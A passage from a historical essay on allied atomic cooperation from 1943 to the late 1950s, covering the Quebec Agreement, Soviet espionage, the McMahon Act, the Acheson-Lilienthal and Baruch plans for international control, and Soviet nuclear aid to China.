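Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement, which had five terms, at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they explained that the bomb was vital to "our common safety in the present War", that pooling brains and resources would bring it sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful.

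1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, so both governments formally authorised the bombings of Japan, a fact that *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes as underappreciated.
3. Neither would give information about the project to third parties except by mutual consent. This bound Britain towards France, whose scientists had brought it their research and their heavy water in 1940.
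4. Britain gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair, because the United States was bearing most of the expense.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle disputes over what the agreement meant.

The committee's six members were Stimson, Bush and Conant for the United States, Field Marshal Sir John Dill and J. J. Llewellin for Britain, and Howe for Canada. Canada had not signed the agreement, but Churchill had asked for Howe to have a seat, and he sent the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy of the agreement with the news that Roosevelt had accepted, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

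Two weaknesses in the agreement mattered later. It covered commercial rights after the war but not military cooperation, although Churchill wanted a post-war bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill also made the agreement in secret, on their own authority. Neither legislature saw it, and Britain did not publish the text until 1954. The two leaders tried to fix the first weakness at Hyde Park in September 1944 with a private promise to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, but after Roosevelt's death American officials had to ask London for a copy of it.

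### Sharing in practice

Conant's limited exchange had become the rule, and the Combined Policy Committee enforced the limits. Members of the committee and their immediate advisers could know everything. Scientists could exchange information freely with people in the other country who worked on the same part of the research. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee had to approve a separate arrangement each time, based on whether it would bring the bomb sooner.

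James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led the British mission. About two dozen of its scientists went to Los Alamos, while others worked on electromagnetic separation at Berkeley and gaseous diffusion in New York. Those at Los Alamos joined whichever groups needed them rather than forming a national team, and some ran groups. Otto Frisch led experiments on critical mass, Rudolf Peierls led a group calculating how implosion would work, and William Penney studied the effects of blast. None of the British worked at Hanford, where the Americans produced plutonium. Britain therefore ended the war with people who knew how to design a bomb but little practical knowledge of how to make the material for one.

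The Montreal laboratory was the closest thing to a joint programme outside the United States. British, Canadian and refugee scientists, led at first by the French physicist Hans Halban, were to develop a heavy-water reactor there. Britain had sent Halban's team abroad partly to relieve its own strained resources. Soon after the laboratory started work, the Americans restricted exchange, and it was short of information and materials for much of 1943. In 1944 the Combined Policy Committee backed a pilot reactor in Canada, and Cockcroft took over from Halban. The Americans still would not explain how they separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, but they supplied some irradiated uranium, which the Montreal chemists used to work out their own method.

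Cooperation was fuller in uranium buying. The State Department official Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, dates the Combined Development Trust to 13 June 1944. The Trust made purchases under the Combined Policy Committee, and its main target was the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, though Ord adds that low-grade ore is too abundant for such control to last. Buying together kept the two countries from bidding against each other, and neither had to share knowledge with the other.

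The extent of Britain's contribution is still disputed. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, quotes the official American verdict that it was "in no sense vital" and on the technical and engineering side "practically nil". But British writers have claimed that Britain's scientists invented the bomb. Lee thinks each country has tended to describe the partnership in its own favour. Both claims can be partly right, because they concern different years. Britain's largest contribution was persuading the Americans in 1941, two years before the partnership began, that a bomb was practicable. Once the partnership began, the British supplied a few dozen very good people to a project employing more than 100,000.

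### The spies

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, but the following year Peierls, who needed a theoretical physicist, hired him for the bomb project in Birmingham. Fuchs soon offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence. In late 1943 he went to New York with the British mission to work on gaseous diffusion, and in August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion. The Americans had accepted British assurances about the members of the mission and did not investigate him themselves, which shows how a joint programme exposes each partner to the weakest vetting among them.

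The British side had other leaks besides Fuchs. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, passed secrets to Soviet military intelligence. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic energy at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was also a Soviet agent. According to Brown, Maclean informed the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would build atomic weapons. Kimball (2022), in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship*, writes that Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Moscow was aware of the project. That was within about six weeks of the promise at Quebec to tell no third party.

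In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, May and two others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. Historians more often say one to two years. Brown thinks Fuchs's help largely explains how the Soviet Union could explode an implosion bomb in 1949. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American one, and Soviet designers tested an improved design of their own in 1951. This gives Brown's view some support, because it suggests that copying saved them about two years on the weapon itself.

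One argument for a smaller estimate of the time spying saved is that Soviet engineers could not run a production reactor until they had enough uranium, and a bomb design is of no use without plutonium. If ore and construction limited the programme's speed, Fuchs's drawings may have arrived well before anyone could use them. Lavrentiy Beria also distrusted the intelligence and had Soviet scientists repeat much of the work. But the spies told Moscow which methods were worth pursuing, and this saves time however scarce the ore is. The estimates all compare the real programme with an imagined one, so I would not put much weight on the difference between twelve months and twenty-four.

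It is even harder to say how much of this loss the partnership caused. Two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also gave Moscow information about implosion. Without the British mission, the Soviet Union would not have had its best-informed source there, but it would still have had these two.

### The break

In November 1945 Truman, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King declared in a signed memorandum that they desired "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Attlee and Truman understood the phrase differently. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own plants for the common effort and was now entitled to the knowledge needed to build them. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him that it meant designs for a plutonium plant and help in running one.

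In Arneson's account, American officials found several reasons to hold back. A new agreement would have to go on public record at the United Nations, where it might upset the talks on international control. They also thought Britain would be too exposed in another war to be a good place for a plutonium plant. By April 1946 the Combined Policy Committee was deadlocked.

The Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, followed in August. Its main purpose was to move the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission, and early drafts allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, which led to May's imprisonment. Brown notes that the section "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The final law created a category of "restricted data",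 which covered civil as well as military information, and the maximum penalty for passing it on was death. The law made no exception for wartime partners. Churchill later told Parliament that McMahon had said he would not have passed such an act if he had known about the Quebec Agreement.

That may have been politeness, and the dates suggest that the act did not start the break, since cooperation had already stalled four months before Truman signed it. But the act made the break hard to repair, because a president now needed Congress to reverse it.

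Paul, in *Nuclear Rivals*, puts more weight on the change of leaders in 1945, when Roosevelt died and Churchill lost office. The end of the war seems a better explanation, because the Quebec Agreement had one purpose, an early bomb, and had served it by August 1945. A secret agreement between two men is certainly fragile, but Churchill returned to power in 1951, travelled to Washington in January 1952 expecting to shame the Americans into sharing, and came home with nothing tangible. Dwight Eisenhower, a wartime friend who thought the law unreasonable, became president a year later, and restoring the partnership still took five more years.

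Uranium was the exception, as the partners agreed in July 1946 to split new ore equally. Britain, which had no plants yet, stockpiled ore while the American programme ran short. When Congress's atomic energy committee learned of the wartime terms in 1947, it found that Britain held this ore and that American use of the bomb formally required British consent. Washington reopened negotiations that November, mainly to get the ore. In the resulting arrangement of 7 January 1948, known to officials as the *modus vivendi*, Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement, including the consent clause, and most of the new uranium. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine technical areas, as far as their law permitted. Arneson concedes that his government interpreted these areas more narrowly than Britain would have liked. A few months later, during the Berlin crisis, American bombers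 arrived at British bases without explicit terms governing their use.

### Britain's own bomb and the return of exchange

British officials began planning for plutonium production in September 1945. In January 1947 a small group of ministers, which did not include the main economic ministers, secretly decided to build a bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, made the best-known argument for it. "We've got to have this thing over here whatever it costs," he said, because he did not want any successor to be talked to by an American secretary of state as he had just been. Brown dates the remark to the January meeting, while Lee dates it to October 1946. Brown concludes that Britain built the bomb partly because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power, and partly because it feared the Soviet Union.

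The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 led Britain and the United States to resume talks, and Britain pressed for complete collaboration. After Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951. Britain continued alone, with Penney in charge of the weapon, and tested a plutonium bomb off Australia in October 1952, eleven years after the MAUD report. The United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later. In 1954 the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb too.

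By 1957 British bombers were carrying nuclear weapons, so the British and American air forces had reason to coordinate their targets. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans saw that Soviet missiles might soon reach them. In November Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Eisenhower after Sputnik to ask whether the time had come to pool their efforts against the Russians, and soon afterwards the two men issued a declaration promising a fresh start.

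Congress amended the law in the summer of 1958, and the American and British governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. It let them exchange secret information on the design of nuclear weapons, and the United States also agreed to sell Britain a reactor for a submarine. Unlike the 1943 arrangement, it left each country with its own weapons programme and did not require either to get the other's consent before using the bomb. The two programmes have exchanged information and traded some equipment and materials under the agreement ever since, and the governments made it indefinite in 2024.

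### Did access follow bargaining power?

It is tempting to read the whole story as a matter of bargaining, with each country getting as much access as its assets could buy. For Britain the record looks like this:

| Date | What Britain could offer | What access it got |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | A lead in theory | Offer of a joint project at American expense, not taken up |
| Early 1943 | Little that the Americans lacked | Only what it could use at once |
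| August 1943 | Concessions on the invasion of France and commercial rights | Junior partnership, with limits on plant information |
| 1946 | Half of all new uranium ore | Basic science at most |
| January 1948 | Stockpiled ore and the consent clause | Nine limited areas |
| October 1952 | A tested atomic bomb | Almost no change |
| July 1958 | A tested hydrogen bomb, a bomber force and bases | Exchange on weapons design |

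The claim fits the events of 1941 to 1943 well, provided bargaining power includes things unrelated to physics. It also explains why Britain did worse by waiting. Britain's main asset was knowledge, which lost value as the Americans learned more, while the American asset, a set of factories, grew every month.

The claim does not hold for 1946 or 1952. In 1946 Britain had ore that the Americans badly needed. Attlee complained that they cooperated only where they benefited, but he does not seem to have made ore deliveries conditional on receiving information, so the ore gave Britain little leverage. By 1952 the obstacle was American law. Congress had forbidden officials to share what Britain wanted, whatever Britain offered in return.

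American fear of a third country explains some of the timing of cooperation. The United States moved closer to cooperating with Britain in 1941, when it feared a German bomb, in 1949, after the Soviet test, and in 1957, after Sputnik. But in early 1943 it shut Britain out despite still fearing Germany, because by then it expected to finish the bomb without help. A common enemy seems to have led to cooperation only when the Americans also thought their partner had something to contribute.

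Canada's role is hard to explain with a theory based on assets. Villa estimates that a complete halt in Canadian uranium would have reduced the American supply by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, yet Canada got a seat on the Combined Policy Committee and in practice took part as an equal. Britain wanted Canada there as a way to reach American resources, and the United States wanted it there because it expected Canadian support. Stimson told the president late in the war that the Canadians would side with Washington in any serious difficulty. This was not enough to give Canada access to weapons designs under the 1958 law, which allowed the United States to share them only with an ally that had already made substantial progress of its own. Britain qualified, but Canada did not because it had chosen not to build a bomb.

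## Plans for a common atomic authority, 1944 to 1946

The United States was reluctant to share atomic secrets even with Britain, its closest ally, and trusted the Soviet Union far less. Yet between 1944 and 1946 several senior Americans argued for including Moscow, and in June 1946 the American government proposed an international atomic agency to the new United Nations. The early schemes mainly involved openness and inspection, while the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946 proposed common ownership.

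### Telling Moscow before the bomb was used

Niels Bohr presented his proposal for international control of atomic energy to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. He set it out most fully in a July memorandum for Roosevelt. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, he wanted a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He did not say how anyone would verify an agreement, in what order governments would act, or what would happen to existing plants.

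Bohr's case was stronger on timing. In 1944 nobody had a bomb, and the United States could have raised the subject with Stalin as one ally consulting another. Once it had destroyed a city, the same proposal would sound like an attempt to impose terms. Approaching Stalin would also have revealed less than it seemed to, because Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, as Roosevelt knew. But Stalin had heard nothing from Roosevelt about what the Americans meant to do with the bomb after the war.

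At Hyde Park on 18 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the project with a view to an international agreement on control. This was the first point of their aide-mémoire, which Churchill later copied for Washington in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. In the third point, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, although Bohr had left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression. Vannevar Bush and General Groves, who guarded the secret, were evidently less worried about Bohr than the two leaders were. Five days after Hyde Park, Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that he and Groves both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters.

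Bush and James Conant had helped to shut the British out in early 1943, but on 30 September 1944 they advised Stimson to share the basic science with all countries and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. They also suggested inspections by an international organisation. They expected other countries to catch up within four years and thought that excessive secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Their forecast was good, since the first Soviet test came a little under five years later, but few in Washington shared it. In 1948 Groves was still telling magazine readers that Soviet industry could not come close to repeating the American achievement, and anyone who believed him had little reason to give up the monopoly.

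Stimson's support for international control varied with how flexible he thought the Soviets were and how far he thought American work on the bomb had progressed. On 11 September 1945, three weeks after Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb, Stimson, who was about to retire, sent Truman a memorandum that was close to Bohr's position. He wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly, with British backing, and offer to stop work on atomic weapons if the British and the Soviets did the same. He warned that negotiating while making a show of having the bomb would deepen Soviet suspicion, and he did not expect Moscow to take seriously a proposal from a large group of nations.

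Truman chose the larger forum anyway, and in November he joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in calling for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Stalin agreed to one in December, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946. Up to this point nobody had proposed that Americans and Soviets build anything together. Bohr, Bush, Conant and Stimson wanted to exchange knowledge or limit weapons, and each country would have kept any programme it had.

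### The Atomic Development Authority

Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position, and the committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer and three executives, one each from a telephone, a chemical and an electrical company. The consultants at first expected only to list the options and their weaknesses, but seven weeks later they agreed on a single plan.

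Their first doubt about inspection was whether inspectors would know enough. An inspector cannot look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of, so inspectors would have to know at least as much as the people they were checking. But scientists that good would not want a career in auditing. Those who took the job would be foreigners with legal privileges, questioning people of every rank and keeping track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Each visit would imply that the host government might be lying. Even a government that had signed in good faith would have a reason to cheat, because it would suspect that others were secretly at work.

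The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If states may run large reactors for power, an inspector who finds one has to work out what its owners intend. The consultants wanted only an international body to run large reactors and mine uranium. Any other such reactor or mine would then be illegal whatever its purpose, and finding one would itself be a warning. The plan was more workable because no chain reaction was possible without uranium and rich deposits seemed to lie in relatively few places. They included thorium as a precaution, since a reactor that already has uranium can turn thorium into bomb material.

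The consultants' proposed international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have belonged to the United Nations and recruited its staff worldwide. It would have owned or leased all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and done the mining and refining. It would also have built and run the enrichment plants, the plutonium reactors and the chemical plants that extract plutonium. Only the Authority would have had the right to do research on atomic explosives. The consultants thought this necessary because an agency that fell behind in bomb design could not tell which activities were dangerous, and they expected these to change.

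States, universities and companies could do the rest, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with more supervision, operate power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. National reactors would supply only about half of all atomic power, because for each kilowatt they produced, the Authority would have to generate roughly another in making their fuel. The Authority's engineers would visit these stations mainly to give technical advice and would be well placed to notice misuse. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in.

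No international agency could defend a factory against the army of the country around it. The consultants expected a United Nations guard to be little more than a token, so they wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one state seized the plants on its soil, the others could use similar plants on theirs to start making bombs from roughly the same position. This guarded against a sudden lead by putting several states within reach of a bomb. The Soviet Union, which had no production plants in 1946, would have acquired internationally run ones on its territory. An American general could fairly call that a large concession, and it may have been the part of the plan that offered Stalin the most.

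### The mistake about denatured fuel

The consultants could leave power stations in national hands because they believed in "denaturing", which means mixing bomb material with another form of the same element so that it still works as reactor fuel but will not explode. Anyone who wanted a bomb would then have to build a plant to separate the two forms. The consultants estimated that a state diverting the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

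Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that denaturing is not technically possible is right for plutonium but too strong for uranium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 cannot explode unless it is enriched again. The available denaturant for plutonium is plutonium-240, an impurity that wartime designers had already overcome with implosion. More of it makes a bomb less reliable and harder to handle but does not prevent an explosion, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium.

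If the plan had gone ahead as written, countries could have held plutonium fuel that was much closer to a weapon than their neighbours believed. The Authority could have corrected this by leasing only uranium, or by running the plutonium-fuelled stations itself, though this would have left less to national enterprise. The consultants had allowed for such a correction by describing denatured material as unusable by any method then known and saying that further developments might change this. The public was also quick to ask questions. By 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after publication, Groves had convened a group of leading project scientists to review the safety of denaturing, according to a press release reproduced in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

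### What Baruch and Gromyko proposed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch insisted on changes to it because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He addressed the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan.

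| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | Larger role for private firms | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Great-power veto | Not discussed | None on atomic matters | Kept |
| Punishment | Not discussed | Automatic, possibly including atomic attack | Each state applies its own law |
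| First practical step | Survey and control of raw materials | Survey of resources, including Soviet ones | Ban on atomic weapons |
| End of American bombs | Late, with no date | Once no other state can build one | Within three months |

Much of the public argument that summer was about the veto, which let any of the five great powers block a decision of the UN Security Council. Gosling notes that the consultants had deliberately avoided the subject. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment for violations such as illegally owning a bomb. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought this missed the point. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could go to war whether or not the Council approved, and no voting rule would make them fight if they were unwilling.

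The critics were right about punishment, but the veto question also concerned the new authority's other work. A note to the cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) explains that the commission eventually recommended that the great powers have no veto over any of this work. It would have included deciding where to put plants, which mines to open and whom to license. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". His expectation was reasonable, since ten of the commission's twelve members sided with the United States in December.

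Under Gromyko's plan, states would agree never to make or use atomic bombs and would destroy the ones they had, but the industry would stay in national hands. One committee under the Security Council would organise exchanges of information, and another would see that states kept the agreement. The consultants had already rejected a ban of this kind in March, even one with much stronger inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow expected a refusal and wanted the propaganda value, and perhaps also information about the American programme.

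### The staging problem

The American and Soviet plans would both have eliminated national atomic bombs, but they differed most sharply over the order of the steps. The staging problem is the difficulty of ordering the steps of an agreement so that no party is exposed before the others have acted. It was especially hard in 1946 because the United States had the bombs, while the Soviet Union's main protection was that nobody knew what it had.

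American officials quarrelled over stages before the Soviet Union saw a plan. In November 1945 Bush proposed beginning with open science, then introducing inspection and the gradual exchange of industrial knowledge, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version, a month later, allowed one stage to start before the previous one had finished. Byrnes then left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

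Under the sequence the United States proposed in 1946, it would first explain enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. This would expose it slightly, because it could not take the information back, but it would keep its bombs and plants and could still withdraw. The Authority would then begin its first job, in both the consultants' version and Baruch's, which was to survey raw materials. This would expose the Soviet Union, because foreign geologists would learn where its ore was, and perhaps how far its programme had got, while American factories went on making bombs. The United States could withdraw at this point having lost almost nothing, which is why Zaidi and Dafoe speak of a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union could also withdraw, but the surveyors would keep what they had learned.

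In the next stage the Authority would build plants in other countries, using American industrial knowledge. The United States would then lose much of its lead, and a host government might seize a plant, but the Americans would still have their own plants. The United States would give up its bombs last. Baruch's condition was that the Authority first be able to ensure that no other state could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The consultants had assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any time during the transition. Soviet officials could read this assurance too, and *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process.

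Wallace told Truman in July that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the United States did not know how far Soviet science had progressed or what ore the country had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet Union had some reason to fear that disclosure would expose it to attack. While the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to prevent a Soviet one, and American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet sites. A survey reliable enough to reassure Washington would also have helped those planners find targets, a problem scholars now call the transparency-security trade-off.

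Gromyko's sequence put the United States at risk first. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty coming into force, while its army was going home from Europe. OSTI's *International Control* gives the perceived threat from Soviet troops there as the reason Washington refused to surrender its deterrent without adequate controls. The Soviet Union would have given up nothing at this step because it had no bombs. It could then have kept working in secret and used its Security Council veto if the control committee became suspicious. The danger to the United States would have been partly reversible, because the plan left in place the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the knowledge of how to run them, and the Soviet Union was three years from its first test.

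It would have been fairer for the United States to stop making bombs on the day the survey began, which the plan allowed because the consultants had left the stopping date open. The exchange would still have been uneven, because a government can restart a factory but cannot make the location of a mine secret again. A pause would also have hurt the Americans more than it might seem, as they had only 13 bombs even at the end of 1947. Barnard and colleagues recognised that the order of the steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but they treated it as separate from the design and left it to the negotiators, who never resolved it.

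### The vote of December 1946

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved its first report to the Security Council on 30 December 1946. The report included proposals that Baruch had made earlier that month. The Australian delegation to the United Nations cabled home the same evening that ten members had voted in favour and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, had abstained. Kihss (1946) gave the same count in a news report from the meeting.

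Later accounts differ on where and when the vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe at one point place it in the Security Council, and OSTI dates it to 31 December. The Council could not have produced ten votes and two abstentions, because it had only eleven members, all listed in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). The commission had twelve, because Canada also sat on it. The same record shows that the Council was still discussing the report on 14 February 1947. It gives 31 December as the date of the letter that sent the report to the Council, which probably explains OSTI's date.

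The commission could only recommend, so a Soviet abstention there blocked nothing, but it led everyone to expect Soviet opposition in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Before the vote Gromyko objected that the report did not place control firmly under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the United Nations Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have been the first step. The Australians complained that he was taking the talks back to where they had stood in June. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report, and the debate continued into 1948 without an agreement.

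### Whether there was ever a chance

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and that removing one would not have prevented it. Many American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected to stay ahead for years. Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies made openness harder to defend in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. They think the outcome might have changed only under drastically different conditions, such as if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior place in the world or the two powers had been militarily equal.

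Soviet documents support this verdict for 1946. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last three months of that year. In October Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, so in November Molotov suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. In the cables, neither man considers what inspectors would be allowed to see or whether to pause the Soviet programme. Holloway concludes that the two men followed the negotiations carefully, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

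Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko knew both Stalin and the negotiations, but he was speaking after a long arms race, when the outcome must have looked inevitable. A draft instruction of November 1948 is better evidence of how fixed the policy was. Under it, Soviet delegates were to treat production quotas for each country as useless unless atomic weapons were banned first, the same demand the Soviet Union had made two years earlier.

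The argument for a missed chance is stronger for 1944. The American historian Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), treated Roosevelt's rejection of Bohr's advice as a real choice that narrowed Truman's later options. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that the obstacles they list were connected, and that the strategic problem contributed to both the lack of support and the confusion in policymaking. If so, it matters a great deal that the strategic problem was smaller in 1944, when there was no American stockpile to protect, no atomic bomb had been dropped on a city, and Stalin had not yet ordered a crash programme. The staging problem would have been easier because each side had less to give up.

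However, Roosevelt and Churchill wanted the bomb for the war and had promised each other to keep working on it afterwards. Stalin's spies were supplying him with American secrets without his having to make diplomatic concessions, so he might well have accepted any information he was offered and carried on as before. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. If he is right, the failure depended partly on Stalin's survival, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was overdetermined.

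The surviving evidence is not enough to choose between these views of 1944. The cables that Holloway uses date from after Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. More Soviet documents might show how Stalin understood Roosevelt's silence, but they could not contain his answer to an offer, because nobody made him one.

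## Joint programmes among allies after 1945

After plans for a world atomic authority failed, governments that wanted help with a dual-use technology turned to their allies. The Soviet Union helped China towards a bomb, and France, West Germany and Italy briefly planned to make nuclear weapons together. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations, and the United States and its allies set up Intelsat to run communications satellites. Both weapons programmes ended within three years of their main agreements. Urenco is still operating, and Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until 2001.

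### The Soviet Union and China

Soviet nuclear aid to China began with civil technology. In the mid-1950s Moscow agreed to supply reactors and a cyclotron and to train Chinese scientists, and China agreed to sell it surplus uranium, according to the Nuclear Museum. Shen and Xia (2012) conclude from Chinese archives, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, that from the start Mao wanted the work to lead to weapons. Chinese officials repeatedly told their Soviet counterparts that they wanted to learn how to make bomb material, but the Soviet side did not respond.

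Khrushchev seems to have changed his mind because of domestic politics. In June 1957 he defeated rivals in the Soviet leadership, but he still wanted the backing of other communist parties, and on 5 July he sent a colleague to China to get Mao's. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told the Chinese that Moscow would help with the new weapons. Shen and Xia infer from this timing that Khrushchev offered the help in return for Mao's support. The inference is fairly strong, because in March Moscow had offered little more than five teachers, places for 50 students and two samples of an outdated missile. The formal agreement came on 15 October, eleven days after Sputnik, but Moscow had decided in principle before the launch.

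Under the agreement the Soviet Union would provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, the uranium gas to start the plant, sample missiles and help in designing a test site. This was closer to assistance than to a full joint programme, because China owned the plants and no common body governed the work. But both countries supplied staff, with Soviet specialists doing the main design work and Chinese engineers doing the construction and secondary design.

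Moscow withheld much from China. Each specialist who lectured on the bomb could discuss only the part he had worked on in a 1951 design, and Soviet leaders refused to share a later design. When a missile expert, Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev, asked whether he could lecture on more than tactical missiles, his commander told him not to answer Chinese questions. China received an advanced research reactor but not the technology for the diffusion barrier, the membrane that had also delayed the Manhattan Project. Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from the Chinese, which Shen and Xia call an exaggeration.

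The Sino-Soviet alliance began to fail in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union publicly promised China nuclear protection during the crisis, so it shared the risk of a policy it had no say in. Around the same time, an American-made Sidewinder missile fired by a Taiwanese aircraft landed in China without exploding. China put off Soviet requests to examine it, then handed it over months later without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev thought Mao too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons.

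Soviet officials then found reasons not to deliver the teaching model. They asked for a special storeroom, decided that it was not secure enough, and approved a better one. Meanwhile the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote to Beijing that delivery would have to wait, because Western governments might use it as a reason to abandon talks on a nuclear test ban. They argued that China would not need the data for at least two years, and that the matter could be reviewed then. They closed by promising that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp (translated in Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1959). The test-ban talks were a real consideration, but the storeroom delays suggest that Khrushchev had been looking for a way to avoid delivery for some time.

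Moscow intended this as a warning and went on supplying other military technology. It tightened its restrictions after the two leaderships quarrelled openly in October 1959, and by 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Of 30 planned nuclear industrial projects, nine were complete, and China had to shut down another nine for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. China still tested a bomb in October 1964, through a project code-named 596 after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

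A report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) even says that the split helped China by putting its programme on a successful course that would have been unlikely if it had kept relying on Soviet help. Shen and Xia think the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but may also have strengthened Mao's determination. Their view fits the evidence better. In 1959 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, planned to spend eight years on the bomb. His engineers needed a little over five, but they were working in an industry that Soviet specialists had largely laid out. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the cancellation a blunder. The cancellation came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow with no leverage over the people building it.

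### France, West Germany and Italy

France had wanted others to share the cost of enrichment since the mid-1950s. In the talks that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, it urged the six member states to build an enrichment plant that could serve civil or military programmes, but they never did. The six were at different stages in their research and had different military ambitions, according to *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, a page from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration.

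West Germany was a natural partner because it had money and industry but could not easily build a bomb at home. To regain most of its sovereignty in 1955, it had to declare that it would not produce atomic weapons on German soil (Lutsch, 2015, *The Persistent Legacy*). A plant in France would not break that promise. West German leaders also wanted some say over weapons that might explode on their territory.

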